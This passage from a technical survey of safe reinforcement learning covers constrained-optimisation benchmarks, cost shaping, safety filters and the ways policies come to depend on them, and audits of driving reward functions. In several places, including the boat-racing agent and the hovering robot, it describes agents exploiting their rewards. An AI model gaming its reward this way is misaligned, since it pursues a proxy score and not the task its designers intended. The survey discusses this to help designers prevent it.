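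Belouadah and colleagues compared their algorithm with eleven others over five training runs, also with a limit of 25. Point is a simple robot that moves around the plane, and Car is a wheeled one. These are some of their results:

| Algorithm | Point: return | Point: cost | Car: return | Car: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.8 | 23.7 | 27.1 | 24.0 |
| APPO (Lagrangian with an extra quadratic penalty) | 23.1 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 25.0 |
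| PPO with the plain Lagrangian method | 21.8 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 26.8 |
| CPO | 22.6 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 27.4 |
| C-TRPO (relative of CPO with a barrier) | 19.3 | 24.8 | 23.1 | 28.3 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled λ | 6.4 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 24.6 |

Only the first two algorithms in the table met the limit with both robots. CSPO had the higher return of the two, but the confidence intervals overlap for both robots, so its lead is uncertain. The PID method held the cost close to the limit but earned about a quarter as much reward as the leaders, so a steadier penalty weight does not guarantee a useful policy. *CAPO* (Liu, Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) also reports that CPO's cost stayed above 25 on the Point version after training had stabilised. The paper's own method exceeded the limit less often than CPO and earned less reward.

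Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero and used level 2 of the task, which has the most hazards. CPO concentrates on reducing cost whenever it can't find an update that meets the limit, and ignores the reward in the meantime. Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, asks each update to achieve only 75% of the cost reduction available at that point and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. For the Point robot, they report:

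| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO with the Lagrangian method | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO with the Lagrangian method | 0.1 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |
| CUP (projects each update back towards the limit) | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |

None of the algorithms came close to zero violations. The two safest had negative returns, which on this task means the robot moved away from its goals more than towards them. SB-TRPO was a better compromise, but about a third of its episodes still contained a violation, and those episodes had an average cost of roughly 56. Its average cost over all episodes was 18, well under the usual limit of 25, even though the robot often spent long stretches in danger.

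Wagner and colleagues point out that λ can only increase when the limit is zero, so the low scores also depend heavily on its starting value. When they relaxed the limit to 15 for the other algorithms, the robots became less safe, with no substantial gain in reward on easier tasks and only a modest gain on harder ones. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the robot is in use, such as the safety filters covered in the next section.

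### When costs are rare

A limit on rare events is hard to enforce because the algorithm has to measure how often they happen. On the direct route, a batch of 100 trips contains no crash 37% of the time. After such a batch, λ falls even though the robot's true crash rate is twice the limit. Larger batches make the estimate more reliable but slow down training.

The designer may also have no cost function. Someone watching a robot's run might be able to tell that it was unsafe but not which steps made it so. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) trains a model on whole runs, each labeled only as safe or unsafe. After each step, the model estimates the probability that the run is still safe. The step's safety score is the ratio of that estimate to the previous one. If the estimates are 0.98, 0.98 and 0.20, the third step has a score of about 0.2 and accounts for nearly all of the drop in estimated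 safety.

Multiplying the scores gives the probability that the whole run is safe. Taking the negative logarithm of each score turns the product into a sum, so the Lagrangian method can use each term as an ordinary per-step cost. To keep at least 90% of runs safe, Low and Kumar limit the expected sum to −log 0.9, or about 0.105.

Without discounting, this limit is stricter than the requirement it replaces. Suppose the model assigns 5% of runs a 1% chance of being safe and the rest a 100% chance. About 95% of runs should then be safe, but the policy fails because the expected sum, 0.23, exceeds the limit. However, Low and Kumar also discount the sum, which weakens the limit for late violations. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation on step 500 counts for less than 1% of its undiscounted value.

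The TraCeS method kept its average cost below the hidden limit of 25 on all twelve tasks tested, which involved moving in circles, running and keeping to speed limits. The tests did not include the Goal task. On one task where a car drives in a circle, TraCeS earned a reward of 17.4 at a cost of 11.3, compared with 18.3 at a cost of 23.5 for a Lagrangian method that was given the true costs. On one speed-limit task, it earned about a fifth less than the Lagrangian method. On the eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, it used roughly 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs per task, plus earlier data used to prepare the model.

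A script generated the labels from the true costs, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles human labeling errors. The model also attributes a violation mostly to the steps just after the total cost passes the limit of 25. That is reasonable given the labels, which depend only on whether the total is above the limit, but it means the model learns when a run becomes unacceptable and may provide little information about the first 25 unsafe steps.

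### Reshaping the cost

If the designer does have a cost function, potentials can make its signal more frequent. *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) assigns a higher potential to situations closer to a violation. The agent incurs extra cost when it moves towards a violation and recovers that cost when it backs away, so it receives a warning before one occurs.

Shaping the reward leaves the best permitted policy alone, but shaping the cost changes the total that the limit applies to. With a potential of zero at every ending and the same discount factor in the cost and the shaping term, the intermediate terms cancel and

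expected shaped cost = expected cost − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the starting state. To keep the same policies within the limit, the designer has to replace d with d − Φ(s₀), or subtract the average potential if the starting state varies.

Forgetting to lower the limit can cause a large error when the limit is small. Suppose the two-route robot's potential is 0.004 at the start, 0.01 just before the dangerous spot and zero after it. Every policy's shaped cost is then 0.004 below its true cost, so the limit should drop from 0.005 to 0.001. If the designer leaves it at 0.005, the robot may take the direct route on 90% of its trips instead of 50%, and its crash rate rises to 0.9%.

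Refunds can also make the cost negative on some steps. Some methods rule this out, including TraCeS, which assumes that a later step can never make an unsafe run safe again.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* tested CPO with and without a reshaped cost and measured the true cost in both cases. Reshaping the cost almost completely made up for the violations caused by the algorithm's approximations, although CPO nearly met the limit without it.

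### Penalties that begin before the limit

The Lagrangian method reacts to violations after they happen. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, make the price rise as the policy approaches the limit. If the average cost is below the limit by an amount s, the price is

1/(τs)

where τ is a number that the designer chooses. Once s is below 1/τ², the price stays at its maximum, τ.

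For the two-route robot, this has an unexpected benefit. The price now depends on how often the robot takes the direct route, so exactly one mixture of the routes is best:

| τ | Share of trips on the direct route | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1% |
| 30 | 38% | 0.38% |
| 100 | 46% | 0.46% |

With τ at 30 or 100, the robot keeps a margin below the limit of 0.5%, which reduces its return by at most 1/τ. With τ at 10, the penalty cannot reach the 27 needed to deter the robot, so the method fails. The designer therefore still needs a rough idea of the right penalty, although any sufficiently large τ works in principle.

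Yang and colleagues tested their algorithm, PCPO (not the older algorithm with the same initials), on four simulated walking robots with speed limits. Its average cost stayed below the limit for all four robots and varied much less than with a Lagrangian method. For one robot with a cost limit of 450, PCPO had a cost of 432 ± 16, while the Lagrangian method had 515 ± 294. PCPO also earned more reward on average. However, PCPO also includes an extra reward for exploring safely near the limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the early penalty.

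Hazra and colleagues turn the penalty into a small incentive to reduce cost further when the policy is within the limit. The incentive levels off, because an agent that kept gaining from lower costs might stop pursuing its goal. A setting called α controls how far below the limit the agent still gains from reducing its cost. By their formula, when the cost is 1 below the limit, the incentive is at 14% of its full strength with α at 0.5, but only about 0.005% with α at 0.1. An agent with the lower setting therefore has almost no incentive to reduce its cost until it is very close to the limit. They used 0.1 for the Goal task and report that the policy often exceeded the limit there while earning much more reward.

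*Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) multiplies the reward by a weight that depends on the episode's cost so far plus its predicted remaining cost. With a limit of 25 and the paper's example settings, the weight is 0.89 when that sum is 23, zero at 25 and −8 at 27. This applies the limit to each episode, which is closer to what most people mean by a limit than applying it to an average over episodes.

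However, the formula assumes that rewards are positive. A progress reward is negative when the robot retreats, and multiplying it by −8 makes it positive. A robot with a forecast of 27 would earn eight times as much for retreating from its goal as it normally earns for approaching it, even if the retreat led through a hazard. When rewards can be negative, a designer should subtract a penalty instead of changing the reward's sign.

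### A limit does not repair a faulty reward

A constraint controls only the cost and leaves everything else to the reward. Singha (2026) objects in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still engage in reward hacking.

The robot that earned more by hovering near its goal than by finishing can still hover under a limit of zero crashes, because it never crashes if it takes the detour first.

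ICLR Blogposts uses OpenAI's boat-racing agent to introduce constraints. The agent circled the same targets and crashed into other boats, yet scored about 20% more than human players. A limit on crashes could prevent the collisions, but the agent would still have no reason to finish the race if it could circle the targets without crashing.

Constraints are useful because they limit the damage, and a robot that crashes may injure somebody, while one that hovers wastes electricity. But they limit only the harm that the cost function counts, and designers can get cost functions wrong too. For instance, a cost for each step in a hazard encourages the agent to rush through it, just as a per-step distance penalty encourages rushing.

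Constraints also make the reward easier to write. Without penalties for collisions and near misses, the designer can focus on the task and choose terms that are hard to exploit, such as a terminal reward with potential-based shaping. The designer could also rule out hovering by turning part of the task into a constraint, such as requiring the robot to arrive on at least 95% of its trips, but would have to anticipate the hovering first.

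Singha's own approach gives the reward less weight where it is uncertain. The method trains several value estimates and collects several ratings of each action, and it treats disagreement among the estimates or among the ratings as a sign of uncertainty. Singha suggests combining this with constraints, so that each protects against a different failure. In grid worlds with simulated raters, the method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%.

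The method assumes that faulty rewards are also uncertain. This is plausible for a reward learned from human ratings, but less so for a proximity reward that a designer wrote as a formula, because the formula gives the same number every time. After the robot has hovered near its goal for long enough, its value estimates for hovering may all be similarly high, and they would be accurate for the reward they were trained on.

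## Safety during training and safety of the finished policy

People use "safe reinforcement learning" to describe two different claims. One is that an agent did no harm while it was learning, and the other is that the policy it learned is safe on its own. An agent that learns a safe docking approach after thousands of simulated crashes meets only the second claim. Another agent might get through training without a crash and then crash on its first flight alone, in which case only the first claim holds. In a simulator, only the safety of the finished policy matters, because simulated crashes do no damage. A robot that learns in a real building also needs to be safe during training.

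Penalties and cost limits mainly support claims that the finished policy is safe, while safety filters support claims of safety during training. With penalties and cost limits, an agent usually has to break a rule before it can learn the consequences.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks each action before the machine carries it out. It blocks any action that would take the machine out of the safe set, the states from which it can still avoid a violation.

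A switching filter, or simplex filter, passes the agent's action unchanged if it is safe and otherwise hands control to a backup controller. In the pendulum task of the 2022 study by Hamilton and colleagues, the filter simulates one step of the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the backup controller, which pushes the pendulum back towards upright. If the pendulum would pass its limit at any simulated step, the backup controller takes over immediately.

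A minimal-correction filter looks for the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a common rule for this, called a control barrier function. Let h be the distance left before the robot enters a forbidden zone. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The robot may approach the zone, but only at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. With α at 1 per second, a robot half a metre from the zone may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. If it proposes 0.8 towards the zone and 0.6 sideways, the filter cuts the first number to 0.5 and leaves the second alone.

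A switching filter intervenes only at the last moment, while a minimal-correction filter makes small changes much earlier. Hamilton and colleagues tested both kinds on docking agents that had learned to respect a speed limit without ever training with a filter. The switching filters intervened about once per episode, and the minimal-correction filters more than 130 times.

### The 880-agent study

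Hamilton and colleagues studied how training with a filter affects the finished policy. They suspected that earlier comparisons had favoured the safe methods, for example by giving only those methods easier starting positions. Their study covered two-dimensional docking, three-dimensional docking and the pendulum task, with two learning algorithms and up to four filters, for a total of 88 configurations with ten independent training runs each. They tested each finished agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

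The docking agents received a terminal reward of +1 for docking or −1 for failure, and earned 0.0125 for each metre of progress. In some configurations they also lost 0.1 for each step above a speed limit, plus 0.1 for each metre per second over it. The limit falls with distance, from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at the edge of the docking zone. One step of speeding therefore cancels the reward for eight metres of progress, far more than the spacecraft can gain by speeding for one second.

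These are the results for two-dimensional docking with PPO and a switching filter that uses a predefined safe set. Violations are steps above the speed limit:

| Training | Violations per episode, filter off | Docked, filter off | Interventions per episode, filter on | Docked, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no filter | 132 | 47% | 269 | 60% |
| Penalty only | 1.1 | 68% | 1.0 | 67% |
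| Filter only | 155 | 83% | 242 | 85% |
| Filter and penalty | 1.2 | 89% | 1.1 | 88% |

The penalty nearly eliminated speeding, with or without a filter in training, which is unsurprising because the other agents' reward had no term for the speed limit. Docking also increased, probably because the penalty taught the agents how to dock as well. A spacecraft that obeys the limit reaches the docking zone at no more than 0.24 metres per second, close to the 0.2 maximum for docking.

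Agents trained with the filter alone docked often but sped even more than those trained with neither. They are the clearest example of the difference between the two claims, because the filter was active throughout their training, yet they broke the speed limit on two thirds of their steps when run without it.

The benefit of adding a filter to the penalty is less certain than it appears from the table. Hamilton and colleagues reported a separate set of unfiltered agents for each of the four filters, but described no differences in how those sets were trained. The sets' docking rates still ranged from 20% to 47% without the penalty and from 68% to 93% with it. The penalty's effect is larger than this variation, but the gap between 68% with the penalty alone and 89% with both the penalty and a filter is smaller.

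Soft actor-critic (SAC), the other algorithm, gave a very different result. In the same task and without the filter, the penalty reduced violations from 375 per episode to 18, but the penalised agents docked in only 0.5% of episodes. Their returns imply that they flew almost all the way to the docking zone and stayed outside until time ran out. Hamilton and colleagues note that the reward values were chosen with PPO in mind. SAC also gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, which it can collect only while the episode continues. With a docking reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worth more than docking if this bonus exceeds 0.01 per step. That may be why the penalised agents stayed outside, though unpenalised SAC agents almost never docked either.

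Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a good reward function generally matters more than safe exploration. They recommend the penalty without a filter, or with one if training itself has to be safe. The evidence comes from three simulated tasks and one set of reward weights. It concerns a precautionary speed limit, and the results don't separate crashes from other failures to dock.

### Why agents come to depend on a filter

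The two-route robot shows how a policy can come to depend on a safety filter. Suppose a filter blocks the direct route and sends the robot on the detour. The robot then earns 8.78 whichever route it proposes, so training does not discourage it from proposing the direct route. Without the filter, the robot may take that route and risk a crash.

A penalty for each intervention breaks the tie between proposing a safe action and having an unsafe one replaced. It need not reduce task performance, because the agent can always propose the replacement action itself and follow the same path without the penalty. Any positive penalty is enough in theory, but in practice noise can hide the weak learning signal from a tiny one.

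In the docking tasks of the 2022 study, the intervention penalty was only 0.001. The other filters in the two-dimensional task show how little it did:

| Filter (PPO) | No penalty: docked with filter / without | With penalties: docked with filter / without | With penalties: violations without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, predefined safe set | 85% / 83% | 88% / 89% | 1.2 |
| Switching, simulated backup | 92% / 34% | 73% / 46% | 148 |
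| Minimal correction, predefined safe set | 96% / 23% | 93% / 80% | 153 |
| Minimal correction, simulated backup | 96% / 19% | 95% / 77% | 156 |

Without penalties, the agents in the third row docked in 96% of episodes, but the filter changed their action on 88% of steps. With penalties, the agents in the last three rows still triggered the filter between 108 and 205 times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.2 or less.

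The published returns suggest why the first row is different. With that filter on, agents trained without penalties still lost about 24 points per episode, which matches the penalty for 242 steps barely above the speed limit. The filter also intervened 242 times per episode, so it seems to have held the spacecraft slightly above the limit instead of below it. Agents trained with penalties received both the speeding penalty and the intervention penalty, so relying on this filter lowered their reward by about 0.1 per step, a hundred times as much as the intervention penalty alone. If this reading is right, the speeding penalty taught those agents to fly without the filter, and their training wasn't strictly free of violations.

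Hamilton and colleagues say that dependence on the filter varied between training runs, and they left the size of the penalty to future work. They also tried recording the filter's action as though the agent had chosen it. In the two-dimensional task, PPO agents trained this way never docked without the filter. PPO learns from actions sampled from its own policy, so actions that the policy would hardly ever produce are poor training data.

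### A much larger intervention penalty

Yang and colleagues used a far stronger signal. Their simulated robot crosses a field of obstacles and earns at most 20 per step for progress. If the filter has to change its velocity by 0.5, the robot loses about 113 on that step. A collision itself costs only 1. They tested the finished policies in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
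|---|---|---|
| No filter, no intervention penalty | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Agents trained with only a filter did worse when run without it than agents trained with no safety measure beyond the small collision penalty. Adding the intervention penalty removed most of this dependence on the filter. With the penalty in place, the filter prevented violations during training but hardly improved the finished policy. Policies trained with and without the filter scored 92.7% and 91.9%, which are too close to separate with 1,000 tests. When random disturbances affected the robot's motion, the gap grew to 91.7% against 87.6%, so training with the filter may make the finished policy somewhat more robust.

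Yang and colleagues then ran policies trained with both measures, without a filter, on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The robot avoided obstacles when an operator commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed 30-centimetre steps that made a policy trained without these measures stumble. They give no collision rate for these trials. In simulation, about 7% of runs without the filter still failed, so there is good reason to keep a filter wherever a collision could injure somebody.

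### Leaving the filter on

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a perfect safety filter does not reduce performance in the long run. A perfect filter blocks an action only if it could lead to a state from which safety is no longer certain. Every safe policy passes through it unchanged, and every filtered policy is safe, so the best filtered policy earns as much reward as the best safe policy. A policy's dependence on the filter may therefore be harmless if the filter always stays on, but the guarantee does not cover the policy alone.

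They tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, using two imperfect filters. The first simulated the backup policy until the car had stopped, and allowed no violations during training in five runs of each of two tasks. The second used a neural network to estimate danger, and allowed some violations but fewer than CPO or an ordinary SAC agent. With either filter, returns were at least as high as those of the comparison methods. The first filter had two advantages that many real machines lack, an accurate simulator and a backup manoeuvre, stopping, that is always safe.

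*FAITH* (2026) also keeps the filter, relying on it for safety both in training and in use, and adds no safety term to the task reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps its filter in both phases too, and reports that robots learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. They can learn this without a penalty when an override sets them back. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter made fewer corrections to a drifting car as training went on. Early in training, the car strayed far enough from its path to end the episode despite heavy corrections.

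An intervention penalty seems worthwhile even with a permanent filter, because the filter can fail when a sensor fails or when the filter's model of the machine is wrong. The robot that succeeded in 98.8% of layouts with its filter succeeded in only 38.7% without it.

### A trainable barrier on a four-legged robot

*SEA-Nav* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the filter part of the policy. A four-legged robot measures distances to obstacles in 41 directions. A neural network proposes a velocity and also sets α, which determines how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle. A barrier then corrects the velocity. The correction is a smooth formula, so gradients can pass through it to the network during training. An extra training term penalises the difference between the proposed and corrected velocities. The robot learns to lower α in tight spaces and raise it in open ones.

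A barrier based only on the nearest obstacle can make a robot jitter in a corridor. If the left wall is 50 centimetres away and the right wall 51, a tiny movement reverses the direction of the correction. Chen and colleagues avoid this by blending all 41 distances. But the blended directions can cancel in the middle of a corridor and make the correction grow without limit, so they add a damping number to the formula's denominator. With their published value of 1, the barrier applies at most half of the correction that the exact rule requires. The blending partly makes up for this by treating a surrounded robot as closer to obstacles than it is. Chen and colleagues state that the barrier gives no certified guarantee.

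They make no attempt to keep training free of collisions, which all happen in simulation. After a collision, the simulator often returns the robot to its state about two seconds earlier so that it can try again. The penalty for contact rises with the square of speed, and is five times as large at 1 metre per second as at a standstill. In the hardest simulated rooms, removing one component at a time had these effects:

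| Version | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Without replay of collisions | 83.0% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Without the barrier | 74.3% | 11.7% | 14.0% |
| Without limits on abrupt or extreme commands | 57.0% | 18.0% | 25.0% |

The barrier more than halved collisions and helped the robot reach its goal. But the last row still includes the barrier and has the most collisions, so a barrier is of limited use if the robot can't carry out its commands.

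On a real Unitree Go2 robot, Chen and colleagues ran ten trials in each of four settings. Added up, the results are:

| Method | Trials that reached the goal | Trials with a collision | Average speed by setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Nav | 39 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1.2–1.6 m/s |
| SEA-Nav with the robot's own sensor and controller | 39 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 0.5–0.9 m/s |
| Three other learned methods | 21 to 31 of 40 | 15 to 18 of 40 | 0.6–2.1 m/s |
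| The robot's built-in mapping system | 36 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 0.3–0.5 m/s |

A trial can count in both of the middle columns, because the robot may bump into something and carry on. SEA-Nav and the built-in system had almost the same number of collisions, so SEA-Nav's main advantage over it was speed. Most of SEA-Nav's lead over the other learned methods came from one obstacle course, where all three of those methods collided in every trial. When a pedestrian crossed the robot's path, SEA-Nav collided in two trials out of ten and each of the other learned methods in one, but ten trials are too few to rank them. Chen and colleagues didn't run the robot without the barrier, so only the simulations show what the barrier contributed.

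### When friction or weight changes

A filter that predicts the next state can be wrong if the robot is heavier or the floor more slippery than expected. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built a filter that adjusts to such changes while the robot is running. It predicts the next state with a weighted sum of functions that were learned beforehand and stay fixed. After the robot moves, the filter recalculates the weights to fit the observed motion, which is quick and requires no retraining.

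Near a hazard, the filter samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It subtracts a safety margin based on recent prediction errors, then picks at random from the safest actions that still pass. If none passes, it takes the least dangerous one. The long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the share of predictions that miss by more than the margin, and ε accounts for steps on which the filter finds no safe action. Kwon and colleagues aimed for a δ of 2%. Even with ε at zero, this would allow 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. If ε were 5%, the bound would rise to 69.

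Kwon and colleagues trained simulated robots with gravity, friction, mass and two other properties set between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested them on values outside this range and with more obstacles. The filter worked best when combined with a training term that steers the policy away from unsafe actions. Together they kept violations low while the robots still completed their tasks. CPO also had few violations but earned less reward, even though it received the true values of the hidden properties. The full safety check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, and the whole method increased running time by 5% to 45%. It has not yet been tested on a physical robot.

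### Safe from the first step

An agent that learns on a real machine needs some knowledge of danger before it starts. Goodall and Belardinelli make this explicit in RECREG, whose backup policy learns to minimise the probability of a violation. The filter divides the permitted risk among the steps, so a limit of 1% over 1,000 steps allows a risk of 0.001% per step. If the designer knows exactly how the environment behaves, the guarantee holds from the start of training. If the agent must estimate the environment's behaviour from data, the guarantee is statistical. If the agent learns only a direct estimate of risk, the guarantee depends on that estimate having converged, so it offers little protection early in training.

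*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy that already meets the safety limit but performs poorly. Before each action, the method adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the further cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the limit is 25 and the cost so far is 15, the learner may act when the forecast is 8, but the cautious policy takes over when the forecast is 12, because the total of 27 exceeds the limit.

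The method uses a terminal reward to discourage such takeovers. The learner practises in a learned model of the world, where a takeover by the cautious policy ends the episode. The learner then receives a terminal reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned from that point. It therefore has a reason to avoid a takeover only when it can do better itself, and the designer doesn't have to choose an intervention penalty.

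A real remote-controlled race car learned this way, making 60 decisions per second with three tyres between it and its goal. Over five training runs, it earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within its cost limit throughout. The limit applies to average cost, so it doesn't rule out every collision. The guarantee holds only if the cautious policy is safe and the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. It also covers the learner and the cautious policy together, so the car still needs the takeover rule after training.

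## Checking a reward function for unsafe incentives

A designer can find many unsafe incentives with pencil and paper. Adding up the return for arriving, hovering, circling and crashing shows which behaviour earns most before any training begins. Knox and colleagues turned this kind of inspection into eight checks:

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of behaving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee such as policy invariance |
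| Ranking of trips | A trip that people agree is worse has the higher return |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours gambles that people would refuse |
| Loopholes | A trained agent keeps doing something undesirable and earns more by doing it |
| Missing outcomes | Something that matters, such as passenger comfort, has no term |
| Redundant terms | Two terms count the same harm |
| Trial and error | The designer changed the reward to help an agent perform better |
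| Incomplete description | The published account omits the discount factor, the endings or the length of a step |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw. Failing one of the other four is a warning to look more closely. For example, a collision penalty and a repair charge both count dents in the car, but only the penalty covers an injured pedestrian, and only the charge covers ordinary wear.

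Checking a reward function for loopholes requires a trained agent. The designer takes a recording of the agent behaving badly, edits out the bad behaviour while changing as little else as possible, and compares the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. If the edited version does, the problem may be poor training rather than the reward.

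### Ranking a crash against a parked car

People find it easier to say which of two drives is worse than to score a single drive. Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car, so the reward function should give it the higher return.

A reward that Jianyu Chen and colleagues published in 2019 for driving through a roundabout fails this test. Every tenth of a second, the car receives its speed in metres per second, up to a maximum of 5, minus 0.1. A collision subtracts 10 and leaving the lane subtracts 1. Knox and colleagues assume a 125-metre route, so at 5 metres per second the car drives for 125 steps before it crashes. Without discounting, its return is 125 × 4.9 − 11, or 601.5, while a car that stays parked until the time limit gets −50. The collision penalty cancels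 only about a fifth of a second of driving reward. It would have to exceed about 660 for the crash to score lower than staying parked.

The same kind of comparison exposes a weakness in progress rewards. Suppose a taxi's only reward is the fraction of the route it completes. Always leaving the passenger halfway then has the same expected return as completing half of all trips and cancelling the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues say they would prefer the second policy. Adding a terminal reward for arrival would give that policy the higher expected return.

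### The crash rate a reward accepts

A reward can rank a certain crash below staying parked and still favour reckless driving. Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing an intersection is an example. The car loses 0.01 on each step of 0.2 seconds, gains 1 for getting across and loses 10 for a collision. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and use the 20-second time limit from the simpler scenarios:

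| Trip | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Successful crossing | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |
| Parked until time runs out | 100 × (−0.01) | −1 |

The indifference point is the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

This gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. A car that crashes on fewer than 16.5% of its crossings earns more reward than one that never sets off. At a 16.5% crash rate, the car completes about five 20-metre crossings for each crash and gets halfway through the failed one, so it travels 0.11 kilometres per crash. The calculation resembles the one for the break-even penalty, but solves for the crash rate instead.

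Knox and colleagues leave out discounting, but applying the published discount factor of 0.99 at every step would lower the accepted crash rate only to about 13%. The time limit has a larger effect. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds in scenarios where obstacles block the car's view. If everything else stays the same, the longer limit raises the penalty for remaining parked from 1 to 3, and the accepted crash rate rises to 35%. Under this reward, extending the time limit to give the car longer to look also raises the crash rate that the reward tolerates.

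### Nineteen driving papers

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They judged that 13 used shaping, for instance by rewarding the car for overtaking or steering straight. They studied ten of the 19 in detail, with help from the original researchers. Eight of the ten used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the task reward or stated any guarantee that it was harmless.

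Nine of the ten rewards could be tested on the crash and the parked car. Seven gave the crash a higher return than the parked car, though one of these was for a racing video game, where crashes injure no one. The two that passed were Isele and colleagues' reward and the one for LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. LeTS-Drive's collision penalty grows with the square of the speed, and its reward gives driving and staying parked the same return at a rate of one crash per 1.02 kilometres.

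Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drivers would be acceptable, which implies that the teenagers drive roughly 2,000 kilometres per crash. The comparison is rough because the human figures cover only crashes reported to the police, and a kilometre of intersections is more dangerous than a kilometre of ordinary road. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

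The collision penalty in Isele and colleagues' reward would have to be about 180,000, instead of 10, to meet the standard set by drunk teenage drivers. An agent that is still learning might avoid such a large penalty by not moving. Knox and colleagues propose keeping the correct penalty in the task definition but starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the agent improves. Starting from a policy that can already drive would also help.

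One suggested way to choose the correct penalty is to express every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20 to a passenger, the penalty for one death should equal the reward for 580,000 trips.

### How experts design rewards

Researchers behind eight of the driving papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the agent behaved satisfactorily. The practice is common elsewhere too. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function this way.

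Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience design reward functions. The participants came from four American research universities, and more than half were PhD students. Each had an hour to train an agent for a small grid game while thinking aloud. The ten participants with the best agents received a bonus. In the game, food is in one corner and water in another. The agent should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

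In a study by Booth and colleagues, a reward of 1 for each step without hunger would have been enough for any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants added shaping. For 53% of them, the best policy under the final reward failed at the real task in at least one layout. The researchers computed the best policies with a planning algorithm, so the failures came from the rewards and not from poor training.

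One participant assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry only, −0.35 to being thirsty only and 1 to being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of states looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away and, on a lucky trip, the agent arrives without becoming thirsty, eats for ten steps and walks back hungry and thirsty. It earns roughly 9 × 0.3 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while a step at the water without thirst earns 0.3.

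In one study, 83% of participants weighed how good each state was while designing a reward function, but only 30% mentioned how rewards would accumulate. Overlooking accumulation can lead a designer to reward a robot for hovering near its goal.

Many participants also fitted the reward to their own agent. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had already tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed with them. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07). Chance differences between training runs may explain some of this, but 1,000 further runs confirmed the most extreme case.

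The game contains nothing dangerous, so the study doesn't measure unsafe designs directly. But it suggests that one agent's good behavior is weak evidence that its reward is well designed. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to specify the task and a second, adjustable one to help the algorithm learn.

### Checking without a known objective

Booth and colleagues could call a reward invalid because they knew the true aim of the game. Nobody has written down the true reward for driving, which raises the question of what a driving reward should be checked against. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem for rewards learned from data.

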